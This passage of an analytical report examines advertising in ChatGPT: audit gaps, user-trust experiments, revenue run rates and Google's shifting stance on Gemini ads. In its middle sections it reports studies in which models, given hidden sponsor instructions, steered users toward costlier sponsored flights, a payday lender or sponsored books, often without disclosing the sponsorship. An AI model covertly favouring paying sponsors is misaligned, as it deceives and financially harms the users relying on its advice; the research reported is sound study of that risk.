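The outside checks OpenAI has arranged mainly serve advertisers. In October, it said it was developing pilots with DoubleVerify and IAS, two companies that check where ads appear. The pilots will assess "brand suitability", meaning whether a company would want its ad beside a given conversation. This may help users a little if it keeps ads out of distressing conversations, but it won't test whether the answer above the ad is biased.

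Academic researchers have begun to study the ads independently. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of who sees ads on the Free and Go plans. Researchers can test OpenAI's promises about where ads appear and who gets them by observing the ads, but they have no similar way to observe how the company trained the model.

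Spain's data protection authority has asked for an EU-level review after the IMDEA research. The request concerns the personal data that chatbots pass to outside companies, so it is relevant to OpenAI's privacy promises but not to whether ChatGPT keeps its answers separate from ads.

An audit of whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers would need to cover both direct and indirect influence. To check for direct influence, an auditor could inspect what information the answer model receives and confirm that none of it comes from the ad system. Checking for indirect influence would require more access, because the auditor would have to see which measures OpenAI uses to train ChatGPT and to choose between new versions, and whether any of them reward ad revenue or conversations about shopping.

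## How ads affect users' choices and trust

Hassabis worried that ads would make people trust an assistant less. Researchers have tested how people respond to ads in chatbots and how models behave when a company tells them to favour a sponsor. Most of these experiments used sponsored answers rather than a separate labelled box like ChatGPT's, so the results only partly apply to ChatGPT.

According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), companies seem mostly to have adapted existing kinds of online ads to their AI products, and to have disclosed no auctions for paid mentions in the text of answers. This means researchers have mostly studied paid mentions, which are more worrying than the ads companies have mostly sold.

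### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

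Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the other three versions, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books they thought the system had promoted. The last column of the table shows how accurately they identified the promoted books, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

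| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

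Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself, since the gap between 22.4% and 26.8% could be due to chance. This counts against the idea that ads become more powerful simply because they appear in a conversation. But Hassabis was concerned about an assistant that has a lot of information about its user, and these participants had one short session with a chatbot that had no information about them.

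The large effect came from what the chatbot wrote. The models praised the sponsored books, but they also raised doubts about the others or described them flatly. Criticising the alternatives predicted sponsored choices better than praise did, but this is a correlation because the researchers did not assign the tactics. ChatGPT could similarly favour one company's bed frame just by mentioning that the other frames sometimes creak. Counting how often ChatGPT named each brand would not detect this.

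Salvi and colleagues did not track people's trust over time, but one part of their experiment comes close to measuring it. Participants could keep the book they had chosen or swap it for $1. About a third kept it, with no significant difference between the five groups. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and let them decide again. The share keeping the book fell by 1.2 percentage points among people who had used the search engine, a drop that could be due to chance. It fell by 3.2 points among those who had used the neutral chatbot and by about 5 points in each group the chatbot had tried to persuade.

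People therefore seem to have minded more when the promotion came through a conversation, as Hassabis might have expected. But a fall of 5 points means only about one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds. They were also choosing cheap books, and might have reacted more strongly if a chatbot had steered them to an unsuitable product that cost more, such as a mattress.

None of the five groups saw an independent answer with a labelled ad underneath. The experiment therefore shows how much influence OpenAI could sell if it broke its promise to keep answers independent of ads, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of ads that comply with that promise.

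### Whether labels restore caution

In the book experiment, the warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Based on the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the result doesn't prove that labels are useless. They tested the labels in a second round of the experiment, on 9–11 February, just after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials and as OpenAI's ad test began, so those participants may have been warier of ads to begin with. Even a fall of 12 points would have left the labelled chatbot far more persuasive than neutral placement.

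An older experiment found that labelling ads can reduce trust even when many people miss the labels. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, with unlabelled ads in its answers, or with labelled ones. About 49% of those shown labelled ads did not notice any ads. People rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers with no ads, but rated the chatbot with labelled ads as less trustworthy and more intrusive. A company that judged its ads only by user ratings could conclude that it should leave them unlabelled.

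Some participants ignored the label and asked the chatbot itself about the ads. This is natural in a conversation, but it relies on the model to answer honestly. In comments on the study hosted by the Federal Trade Commission, Holtz noted that the sample was fairly small and asked whether an experiment with sponsored search results would have come out differently.

Two experiments on other kinds of persuasion suggest that the wording of a label matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a label saying they were dealing with AI. Almost 98% of the second group remembered the label, so they had noticed it, but it did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The researchers found that disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade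 did reduce it.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to agree with them. A warning about its flattery lowered their trust in it slightly, by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and hardly changed how far they followed its advice.

ChatGPT's "Sponsored" label is easier to interpret than the labels in these experiments, because everything in the box is an ad and a reader who notices the label knows which words to discount. In the book experiment, people knew which books were sponsored but still had to work out how the sponsorship had affected the chatbot's descriptions of all the other books. Salvi and colleagues suspected that many did not make this connection.

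The labelled version of the book chatbot is closer to OpenAI's Sponsored Agents, where users also see a label before a persuasive conversation. However, users of Sponsored Agents may expect a sales pitch because they have clicked an ad.

### Ads kept apart from the advice

Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, tested a format closer to ChatGPT's. They matched each of 258 conversations with an ad. They kept the answer the same and placed the ad before it, early in it, late in it or after it, with and without a "Sponsored" label. In each of 3,096 comparisons, people compared two ad positions by answering six questions, including which version they preferred overall and which seemed more trustworthy.

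The researchers turned the answers into scores that add up to 1 across the four positions. A score of 0.25 would mean that people neither favoured nor avoided a position. The scores for overall preference were:

| Position of the ad | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Early in the answer | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Late in the answer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| After the answer | 0.36 | 0.28 |

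People preferred labelled ads to appear after the answer. Based on the scores, about 59% of people with a preference would choose that position over one late in the answer. People also said they would be most likely to click a labelled ad there, so this position suited both users and advertisers. These results support OpenAI's decision to put labelled ads after the answer.

When the ad had no label, people preferred it late in the answer, where it blended into the text. As in Tang and colleagues' experiment, people responded well to hidden ads when judging only how an answer read.

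However, every version contained an ad, so the study shows which position people disliked least, but not whether they would have trusted the answer more with no ad. The researchers also fitted the ad, typically 25 words of text, to the response, even when it came at the end. ChatGPT's box is more clearly separate, and people might react to it better or ignore it.

AI companies would need to ask people about such choices, because models are poor substitutes. Ai and colleagues had eight leading models judge the same comparisons. Even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

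In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) tested ads that were separate from the answers. Their four experiments, with 1,063 people in total, mainly examined which plan people would choose. When they offered a full-featured plan with ads alongside a limited free plan and an expensive ad-free plan, free users tended to move up to it and paying users tended to move down to it. Offering a second ad-supported plan, with fewer ads and a low fee, kept more people on the expensive plan while still attracting free users.

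Many people, then, will accept separate ads in return for a better service. But the experiments didn't test what OpenAI did, which was to add ads to a Free plan that people already used. People may also choose a cheaper plan with ads but trust its recommendations less.

Text, picture and video ads had similar effects on how people engaged with the service, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's newer picture ads. Longer ads did better than short ones, perhaps because the short ones irritated people without telling them much.

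### What models do when told to favour a sponsor

Other experiments tested the models themselves. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants. In instructions that a user would not see, they suggested that the model give priority to certain airlines, which paid the booking company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

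Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. This difference may reflect an assumption that richer users would mind the price less, but those users hadn't asked to pay more.

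The researchers also had users ask to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative anyway. The models did not misstate facts such as the length of a flight, but they failed to mention the sponsorship in about 65% of these suggestions. Claude Opus 4.5, which had been relatively good at resisting the sponsor, failed to mention the sponsorship in 98% of its suggestions.

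In a higher-stakes test, a user in financial trouble asked for help, and the sponsor was a payday lender. GPT-5.1 recommended the lender 71% of the time.

Telling the models to consider only the customer's interests helped in many cases, but it usually had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested only models that had information about sponsors. OpenAI says the model that writes ChatGPT's answers has no such information, and the study's results are a good argument for that design.

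*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found many of the same patterns, including the gap between richer and poorer users. But some rates differed greatly. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mentioned the sponsored alternative in 11 of 100 trials, compared with roughly 80% in the original study. The exact percentages evidently depend a lot on the set-up, and models released since then may behave differently.

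The same paper reports that a one-sentence or so request from the user for a table comparing the options sharply reduced sponsored recommendations. A table makes it harder to pass over a cheaper flight. But people have to suspect a problem before they protect themselves, and the book experiment showed that they rarely suspect one.

### The complaints about app suggestions

In December 2025, two months before the ad test, OpenAI withdrew app suggestions that had annoyed ChatGPT users. Storyboard18's *OpenAI addresses user complaints over "promotional messages" in ChatGPT* reports that paying subscribers saw messages for the exercise company Peloton and the retailer Target.

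TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI's executives responded differently. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that there were no live ad tests and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". Mark Chen, the chief research officer, admitted that "we fell short" and said the company was looking at ways for users to turn such suggestions down or off. According to AiNews, one user who had complained replied "Don't insult your paying users" after OpenAI said that no money was involved.

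This episode supports Hassabis in one respect. If people object to a suggestion that nobody paid for, they may also doubt an answer that no advertiser influenced, so OpenAI could keep its promise and still have trouble convincing people that it had. Schneier on Security described rampant speculation among ChatGPT users in January that they were already seeing paid placements in its answers.

But the complaints don't show how many users were annoyed or whether any of them left. Many came from paying subscribers, who reasonably expected no promotions. The suggestions were also unlabeled. People on the Free plan may be more tolerant of a clearly labeled ad.

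### What people say in surveys

Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reports an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults said they would trust AI search results less if they included ads. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* says Ipsos questioned 1,085 people on 27 and 28 January 2026, almost two weeks before ChatGPT had ads. Respondents were therefore predicting their reaction to something most had not seen. The question was also about AI search results in general, and some people may have imagined ads mixed into the answers.

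*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a much smaller survey from April 2025 that found similar attitudes. Of 48 people, 65% called ads in AI answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable. More than a third of the comments mentioned trust and objectivity. One concern was that people would miss hidden ads because they trusted the AI.

In May, after the launch, the market research company Zappi surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI assistants. In *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, it reported that 25% said they would keep an assistant's memory on but not let it use their information to target ads. Hassabis's argument depends on people sharing a lot with their assistant. If they can keep their data from being used for ads and still confide in the assistant, ads may do less damage than he feared. ChatGPT has a similar setting,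 but users have to find it and believe that it works.

People also don't always act on what they tell pollsters. Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* mentions a survey that included 117 ChatGPT users, 71% of whom were unhappy that OpenAI used their data to train its models. Of those, only 40% immediately switched the setting off. The survey is too small to support firm conclusions about ChatGPT users in general, but it shows that some already distrusted OpenAI for reasons unrelated to ads, and that many accepted a practice they disliked.

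### Why user growth does not settle the question

In its 26 March update, OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of trust and that users seldom dismissed them. However, people who ignore an ad or have stopped taking the advice above it seriously don't dismiss it either.

Trust can also stay high when it shouldn't. In the book experiment, people rated chatting more highly than searching, even when the chatbot was steering them and most didn't realize it. If ads began to bias ChatGPT's answers slightly, OpenAI's measures of trust might not change. Hassabis warned about people noticing a problem and losing confidence, but users may be worse off if they don't notice.

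ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in January 2026 and more than a billion by August. This growth doesn't show that ads did no harm, because the total could have grown for many other reasons, such as better models, new features and the spread of AI in general. For example, if 300 million people had started using ChatGPT during those months and 60 million had left because of the ads, the total would still have risen to 1.04 billion.

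Much of the growth may also have come from people who never saw an ad. For at least the first six weeks, only users in the United States saw ads. OpenAI announced ads for Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in May, and most of continental Europe had none until August.

A count of weekly users also doesn't measure how people use ChatGPT. Someone who used to ask it which mattress to buy, but now trusts its recommendations much less and only has it correct emails, still counts as one user.

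It is just as hard to tell whether ads drove users to competitors, because ChatGPT was losing market share before it had ads. Fortune (2026) reported estimates from the data company Apptopia that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Over the same period, the Gemini app's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, from 1.6% to 15.2%. If ChatGPT's share kept falling after the ads began, the ads might have contributed, but so might whatever was already driving people to competitors.

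### A comparison that would measure the harm

OpenAI could measure the effect of ads by showing none to a random group of Free and Go users. Because the group is random, any later difference in behaviour between it and other Free and Go users would be due to the ads. Existing ad-free users would not be a suitable comparison group, because Plus users pay for more features, and Free users who switch off ads get fewer messages a day and probably disliked ads more to begin with.

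Other companies run experiments of this kind. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025) describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, has withheld certain ads from some users to see how much more they use the app. Snap also uses the results to predict which individuals are most sensitive to ads, and can consider this when choosing what to show them. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) reports an experiment in which an app search platform randomly assigned about 5 million users to groups that saw different numbers of ads, and kept them in those groups for 66 days.

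ChatGPT has enough users for an experiment to detect even a small effect of ads. Suppose OpenAI put a million people in each group and 60% of those without ads were still using ChatGPT six months later. The experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 59.8% among those who saw ads. Researchers would also want to compare how often the two groups asked for advice, how much they shared about themselves and how often they followed recommendations. The experiment should last long enough for people to change their habits.

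OpenAI may already have done something like this, since a claim of "no impact" implies a comparison. But OpenAI didn't say in its March update what it compared or for how long.

Even a good experiment of this kind would miss part of what worried Hassabis. People in the group without ads would still hear that ChatGPT showed ads to others, and might trust it less for that reason. If both groups lost the same amount of trust, the experiment would show no difference.

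Comparing countries could help, because OpenAI introduced ads in some countries months before others. If ChatGPT use had been growing at similar rates in the United States and Britain, but grew more slowly in the United States after February, ads would be one possible explanation. People in countries without ads may still hear about them, however, so researchers could also compare trust in ChatGPT with trust in other AI products over time. The polling company Morning Consult asks people in more than 40 countries every day whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing, according to Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026). A drop in trust for ChatGPT alone, soon after the ads arrived, would be better evidence for Hassabis's criticism than any poll about how people expect to feel.

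## How much money ChatGPT ads have brought in

ChatGPT ads earned little at first, but revenue grew quickly. In early December 2026, ten months after the test began, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that they had reached an annualised run rate of $3 billion. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months, and actual ad revenue for 2026 will probably be under $1 billion.

### The record since February

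OpenAI has not published its monthly ad revenue, so the record consists mainly of milestones it chose to announce.

| Date in 2026 | Annualised run rate | Advertisers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Over $100 million | Over 600 | 1 |
| Late June | Not given | Thousands | 7 |
| 31 August | $1 billion | Tens of thousands | Over 40 |
| 21 October | Not given | Over 100,000 since launch | 89 |
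| Before the holidays | $2 billion | Not given | Not given |
| After Cyber Monday (30 November) | $3 billion | Not given | Not given |

An OpenAI spokesperson gave Reuters the March figures, which appear in *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (Babu, 2026). The June figures come from investingLive's (2026) summary of a report by the news site Semafor. OpenAI published the August and October figures itself, with the October figures appearing in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

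The two most recent run rates are less well documented. Friar gave them at an AI industry event, and EconoTimes reported them in a short article, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

OpenAI had also been giving many advertisers free credits, which could have inflated the numbers. It told the trade publication AdExchanger that the $1 billion counted only money advertisers had spent, not these credits (*ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate*). It is unclear whether Friar's later figures also exclude the credits.

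The number of countries in October was almost certainly 89, the figure OpenAI gave, although news reports disagree. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan* put the total at more than 60 in September, and Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, counted 63 on OpenAI's list the next day. Adding the 26 new countries makes 89.

The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* also adds 26 countries to 63 but gives the total as 83, which looks like a mistake. The figure of 80 comes from PYMNTS, which printed both 80 and 89 in one article, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI adds 26 markets to ChatGPT advertising rollout* (2026). EconoTimes correctly reports 89 countries but wrongly dates the figure to August.

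The Information described the platform as having over 100,000 current advertisers, five times the 20,000 it had at the end of the summer. But OpenAI said that over 100,000 had run campaigns since launch, a count that includes companies that tried the ads once and stopped.

The average advertiser was also spending less. In March, a run rate of $100 million among 600 advertisers came to about $167,000 a year each. By late August, after smaller businesses had joined, $1 billion among 20,000 advertisers came to $50,000 each.

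### Why a run rate can mislead

Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) confuses a run rate with revenue when it cites a March Reuters report as suggesting that OpenAI had "banked over $100 million" in six weeks. At a rate of $100 million a year, six weeks would bring in about $11.5 million. OpenAI had probably earned less than that, because its ad sales had started from zero.

Another problem with the $3 billion figure is that it follows Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Companies raise their ad budgets for the holidays and compete for the same customers, so OpenAI can sell more ads at higher prices. AdExchanger compares the figure to an ice cream company's forecast of a year's sales from July alone.

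A run rate of $3 billion is about $8.2 million a day, and one of $2 billion is about $5.5 million a day. If OpenAI earned the higher amount for five weeks of holiday shopping and the lower amount for the other 330 days, it would take in about $2.1 billion over the year, roughly $900 million less than the $3 billion run rate. If the peak lasted only a few days, the total would be closer to $2 billion.

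A run rate can also understate next year's revenue if the business is growing. The $2 billion rate before the holidays was double the rate in August. If ad revenue keeps growing at that pace, OpenAI could earn well over $3 billion from ads in 2027. The pre-holiday figure is the better starting point for a forecast, and the rate in January and February will show how much of the increase was seasonal.

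### Ad revenue against the 2026 target

In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing someone familiar with the presentations, that OpenAI had told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. The Information's *Ai Monetization* gives a target of about $2.4 billion for 2026.

OpenAI will almost certainly miss the 2026 target, even though its latest run rate is above $2.5 billion. As a rough estimate, ads would bring in about $800 million to $950 million in 2026 if the run rate rose steadily between milestones, reached $2 billion in mid-November and then stayed between $2 billion and $3 billion through December. The total could be nearer $700 million if most of the growth came late in each period.

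A September headline from the research firm EMARKETER, *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*, was too optimistic. By the end of August, OpenAI had probably earned around $200 million from ads. To reach its 2026 target of $2.5 billion, it needed another $2.3 billion in four months, or an average annual run rate of almost $7 billion.

### How much this is per user

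Ad revenue of $3 billion a year works out to $3 per user for a billion weekly users, or $2.50 using OpenAI's October figure of 1.2 billion. A Go subscriber paying the US price of $8 a month brings in $96 a year, as much as ads earn from 32 users at $3 each. Go subscribers also see ads, so OpenAI can earn both subscription and ad revenue from them.

The $3 average includes people who see no ads, such as Plus and Pro subscribers, under-18s, Free users who have switched ads off, and people in countries where OpenAI doesn't sell ads. In March, about 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. If half of the 1.2 billion weekly users now see ads, those users bring in an average of $5 each.

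OpenAI expects this amount to roughly double every year, from $3.50 per user in 2026 to $60 in 2030, according to Mobile Dev Memo's *How can ChatGPT reach $100BN in advertising revenue?* OpenAI also expects 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, but $60 from each of them would be $165 billion, more than its $100 billion target for that year. The $60 figure may be an average over a smaller group, perhaps only the people who see ads. Averaged over all weekly users, the target is about $36 each, more than fourteen times the current $2.50.

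### Beside Google's ads and OpenAI's other revenue

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $295 billion in Google advertising revenue for 2025. At that pace, Google takes in $3 billion in less than four days. ChatGPT ads therefore don't yet threaten the size of Google's ad business, even at their holiday peak.

Ads are also a small part of OpenAI's business. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the company's total annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, a figure that *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) attributes to The Wall Street Journal. Ads made up about 4% of that total at their pre-holiday rate and 6% at their Cyber Monday rate. OpenAI has projected revenue of about $35 billion for all of 2026, of which ads would be 2% or 3%.

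OpenAI's total run rate was the same at the end of November as at the end of September, and its performance for the quarter was almost 20% below internal projections. Ad revenue grew throughout the autumn but was too small to change the total much.

### How advertisers pay

During the pilot, advertisers had to spend at least $50,000 and could pay only per impression, meaning each time ChatGPT displayed their ad. When OpenAI opened Ads Manager in May, it removed the minimum and let advertisers pay per click.

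Paying per click moves some of the risk from the advertiser to OpenAI. Suppose a bed company pays $40 for a thousand impressions. If ten people click, each click costs $4, but if only five do, each costs $8. If the company instead pays $4 per click, five clicks earn OpenAI only $20 from the same thousand impressions. Charging per click therefore gives OpenAI a stronger financial reason to choose ads that people will click on.

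By August, most campaigns used either pay-per-click pricing or outcome-based bidding, in which OpenAI's system tries to find people likely to buy something or take another action the advertiser wants. Advertisers using either method can judge ChatGPT by the same measures they use for search ads, which makes weak results easier to notice.

OpenAI also tried to get firmer commitments from its early advertisers. EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads hit $100 million in annualized revenues, but doubts remain* reports that in the spring the company asked them to sign orders stating how much they would spend and when.

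### What advertisers say about results

The Keyword reported in March that ChatGPT ads were performing below industry benchmarks. In late August, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from their ChatGPT campaigns. OpenAI announced its $1 billion run rate several days later, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B*.

People who complain on LinkedIn are not a representative sample of advertisers. ChatGPT ads can also bring in money even if the complaints are true, because advertisers often pay to test a new kind of ad before they know whether it works. One agency executive told AdExchanger that clients saw "value in being early". Another said that ad buyers get excited about "new and shiny things".

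Much of the criticism AdExchanger collected was about measurement. Rajeev Nair of Lifesight, an advertising measurement company that was an early ChatGPT advertiser, called the platform "very rudimentary". Agencies could not manage several clients' campaigns in one place, and advertisers had no data on how their competitors were doing. Scott Ensign of the agency Butler/Till complained that OpenAI gave almost no guidance on writing context hints, which are advertisers' descriptions of relevant conversations.

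Agencies also described some benefits. Monica Shukla of Mile Marker said the ads had produced additional sales for brands, and Emil Dewy of M+C Saatchi Performance found that ChatGPT users were often more intent on buying than people who see ordinary banner ads.

But many ads appear in conversations that are not about buying anything. Someone who asks how to structure a CV might see an ad for the design company Canva and subscribe two months later. Lifesight has found that people visit brands' websites weeks or months after researching those brands in ChatGPT conversations without ads. Ads may have a similar delayed effect, but Nair said the company needed about six months of data to model it properly. Until then, he expected advertisers to keep paying for ChatGPT ads out of their "test" budgets.

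In August, OpenAI reported that one online shop had achieved a "3x return on ad spend" over 28 days, meaning that it made $3 of sales for every dollar it spent on ads. The shop may not have made a profit. If it spent $1,000 on ads and sold $3,000 of goods that had cost it $2,100, it would have lost $100. Some customers might also have bought the goods without seeing an ad. And because OpenAI chose the example, it is weak evidence of how the typical advertiser does.

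### Whether OpenAI needed the revenue

OpenAI's finances support Hassabis's guess at Davos that it needed more revenue. In documents it gave investors in the summer of 2025, OpenAI forecast that it would spend about $22 billion that year against $13 billion in sales, and that it would have an operating loss of roughly $74 billion in 2028 (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030.

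However, even $950 million in ad revenue, before subtracting the cost of running the ad business, would cover only about 7% of the $14 billion loss OpenAI had projected for 2026. If OpenAI urgently needed cash, it could have raised far more from investors. In February, it was close to completing the first part of a funding round that Bloomberg expected to exceed $100 billion.

OpenAI had a greater need for a source of revenue that could become very large and that investors would believe in. If it met all its ad targets from 2026 to 2030, it would earn about $190 billion from ads, almost a third of its planned infrastructure spending. Rijo points out that by August, with a stock market listing ahead, OpenAI had stopped presenting ads as a test attached to a chatbot and was presenting them as a fourth line of revenue, beside subscriptions, business products and usage fees. John Battelle, who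 wrote a history of Google's early years, called the $1 billion announcement "thirsty" in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026).

OpenAI needed the money mostly for the long term, so it could have waited a few more months for it, which partly supports Hassabis's complaint about timing. But it would have been harder to convince investors that ads would bring in $100 billion if OpenAI had not yet sold any.

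### Whether starting early gave OpenAI an advantage

ChatGPT ads reached a $1 billion run rate in under 200 days, whereas Google's ad business took roughly four years, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did*. But Google began selling search ads in 2000, when far fewer people used the internet and companies were only starting to advertise on it. OpenAI began with about 800 million weekly users, and businesses already knew how to buy online ads. The comparison is better evidence of the size of ChatGPT's audience than of the benefits of starting ads in February.

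That audience would still have been there later. PYMNTS estimates that ChatGPT's share of consumer product research rose from 2% to 30% in two years, and ChatGPT had no ads for most of that time. A company that wanted to reach those shoppers in February 2026 would probably still have wanted to in August.

OpenAI did gain experience and data from ten months of ads. It learned which ads people click on, and measurement companies like Lifesight had time to study whether the ads work. It also signed up its first advertisers when they expected little. Victor Batista of the agency Jellyfish told AdExchanger that once OpenAI's competitors have ad businesses too, advertisers will look harder at what they get for their money. By then OpenAI should have better tools for showing them results. But these advertisers are not tied to ChatGPT and can easily move their test budgets elsewhere.

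By a rough calculation, if OpenAI had waited until August to start and grown at the same pace, it would have earned about $100 million from ads in 2026, some $700 million to $850 million less than it probably will. The difference is about 2% of its projected revenue for the year.

The cost of a later start in future years depends on how large OpenAI's ad business becomes. Under OpenAI's targets, being six months behind in 2030 would reduce that year's ad revenue from $100 billion to roughly $75 billion. EMARKETER, as cited by AdExchanger, expects OpenAI's ads to bring in about $5.4 billion in 2030. If that forecast is more accurate, a later start would have cost OpenAI very little.

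## What Google did about ads after January 2026

Hassabis said at Davos that Google had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, repeating a denial from six weeks earlier. On 8 December 2025, Adweek cited anonymous buyers at advertising agencies who said Google's representatives had told at least two advertising clients to expect ads in Gemini in 2026. Senior Google executives denied the report the same day, according to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout* (2025).

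Dan Taylor, Google's vice-president for global ads, issued the firmest denial. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2025) quotes him blaming "uninformed, anonymous sources who are making inaccurate claims". He added that the Gemini app had no ads, with "no current plans to change that". Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, shared his post.

Adweek and Taylor could both have been right. Sales staff may have told clients about a launch that colleagues were discussing but no executive had approved, and Taylor denied only that a plan existed at the time. Google had thought about ads in Gemini. Three days after Adweek's report, Search Engine Journal's *Google Pushes Back On Adweek Report About Gemini Ads In 2026* included earlier comments by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about what such ads might look like.

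The Gemini app still had no ads in early December 2026, so the agency buyers seem to have been wrong about the date, but they were closer to right about Google's direction.

### From "no current plans" to "open-minded"

Google brought shopping to the Gemini app before ads. In January 2026, it announced a checkout that would let people pay inside AI Mode and the Gemini app. On 11 January, Target and Walmart announced their own arrangements for customers to browse and buy in both places, according to PPC Land's *Why Google won't put ads in Gemini*.

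Checkout in the app can help someone who has already decided to buy a lamp from Target. It also makes the app's recommendations more valuable to shops, because users can buy immediately. Checkout is not an ad, but if Google later sells ads in the app, it will be able to show advertisers which ads led to a sale.

Google announced the checkout alongside Direct Offers, its trial of discounts in AI Mode, and some coverage confused the two. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Now Stuffing Ads Into Its AI Products*, wrote that Google's new ads would appear in the Gemini chatbot as well as in AI Mode. This conflicts with what Taylor and Hassabis said that month. Most likely, the checkout covered both Gemini and AI Mode, while the ads covered only AI Mode.

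Google's position softened in April. On Alphabet's first-quarter earnings call, chief business officer Philipp Schindler said the company was "open-minded" about ads in the Gemini app. He also hinted that an ad format that worked in AI Mode could move to the app, according to PhoneArena's *Remember when Google said Gemini would stay ad-free* (2026).

Google had never said that Gemini would stay free of ads, though PhoneArena presents Schindler's remark as Google going back on its word. The remark is still a clear change in tone from Taylor's denial. It came three months after Davos, and at that point OpenAI had been testing ads for less than three months.

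Schindler's remark is also hard to reconcile with the sharp distinction Hassabis had drawn between search and assistants. If the two differ that much, Google can learn little about ads in the Gemini app from a successful ad in AI Mode.

Schindler may have meant only that AI Mode was a sensible place to start. Google can learn from AI Mode whether an ad fits into a conversation, how often people click on it and whether they then buy. It would then have to test separately whether people who see ads in the Gemini app trust it less or tell it less about themselves.

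### Ads based on email, files and photos

Google kept adding to the ads in AI Mode. In May, it announced more ad formats, including sponsored text written by its Gemini model. In October, it changed what information it could use to choose ads.

In June 2017, Google had promised not to use or scan the contents of Gmail inboxes to personalise ads. At its developer conference in May 2021, it repeated the promise and extended it to Google Photos and the file storage service Drive. Google's privacy policy also stated that it did not show personalised ads based on content from the three services.

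On 16 October 2026, Google added an exception to that sentence, according to MindLounge's *When AI reads your email* (2026). The promise now applies "unless you choose to make data from these services available" to other Google services.

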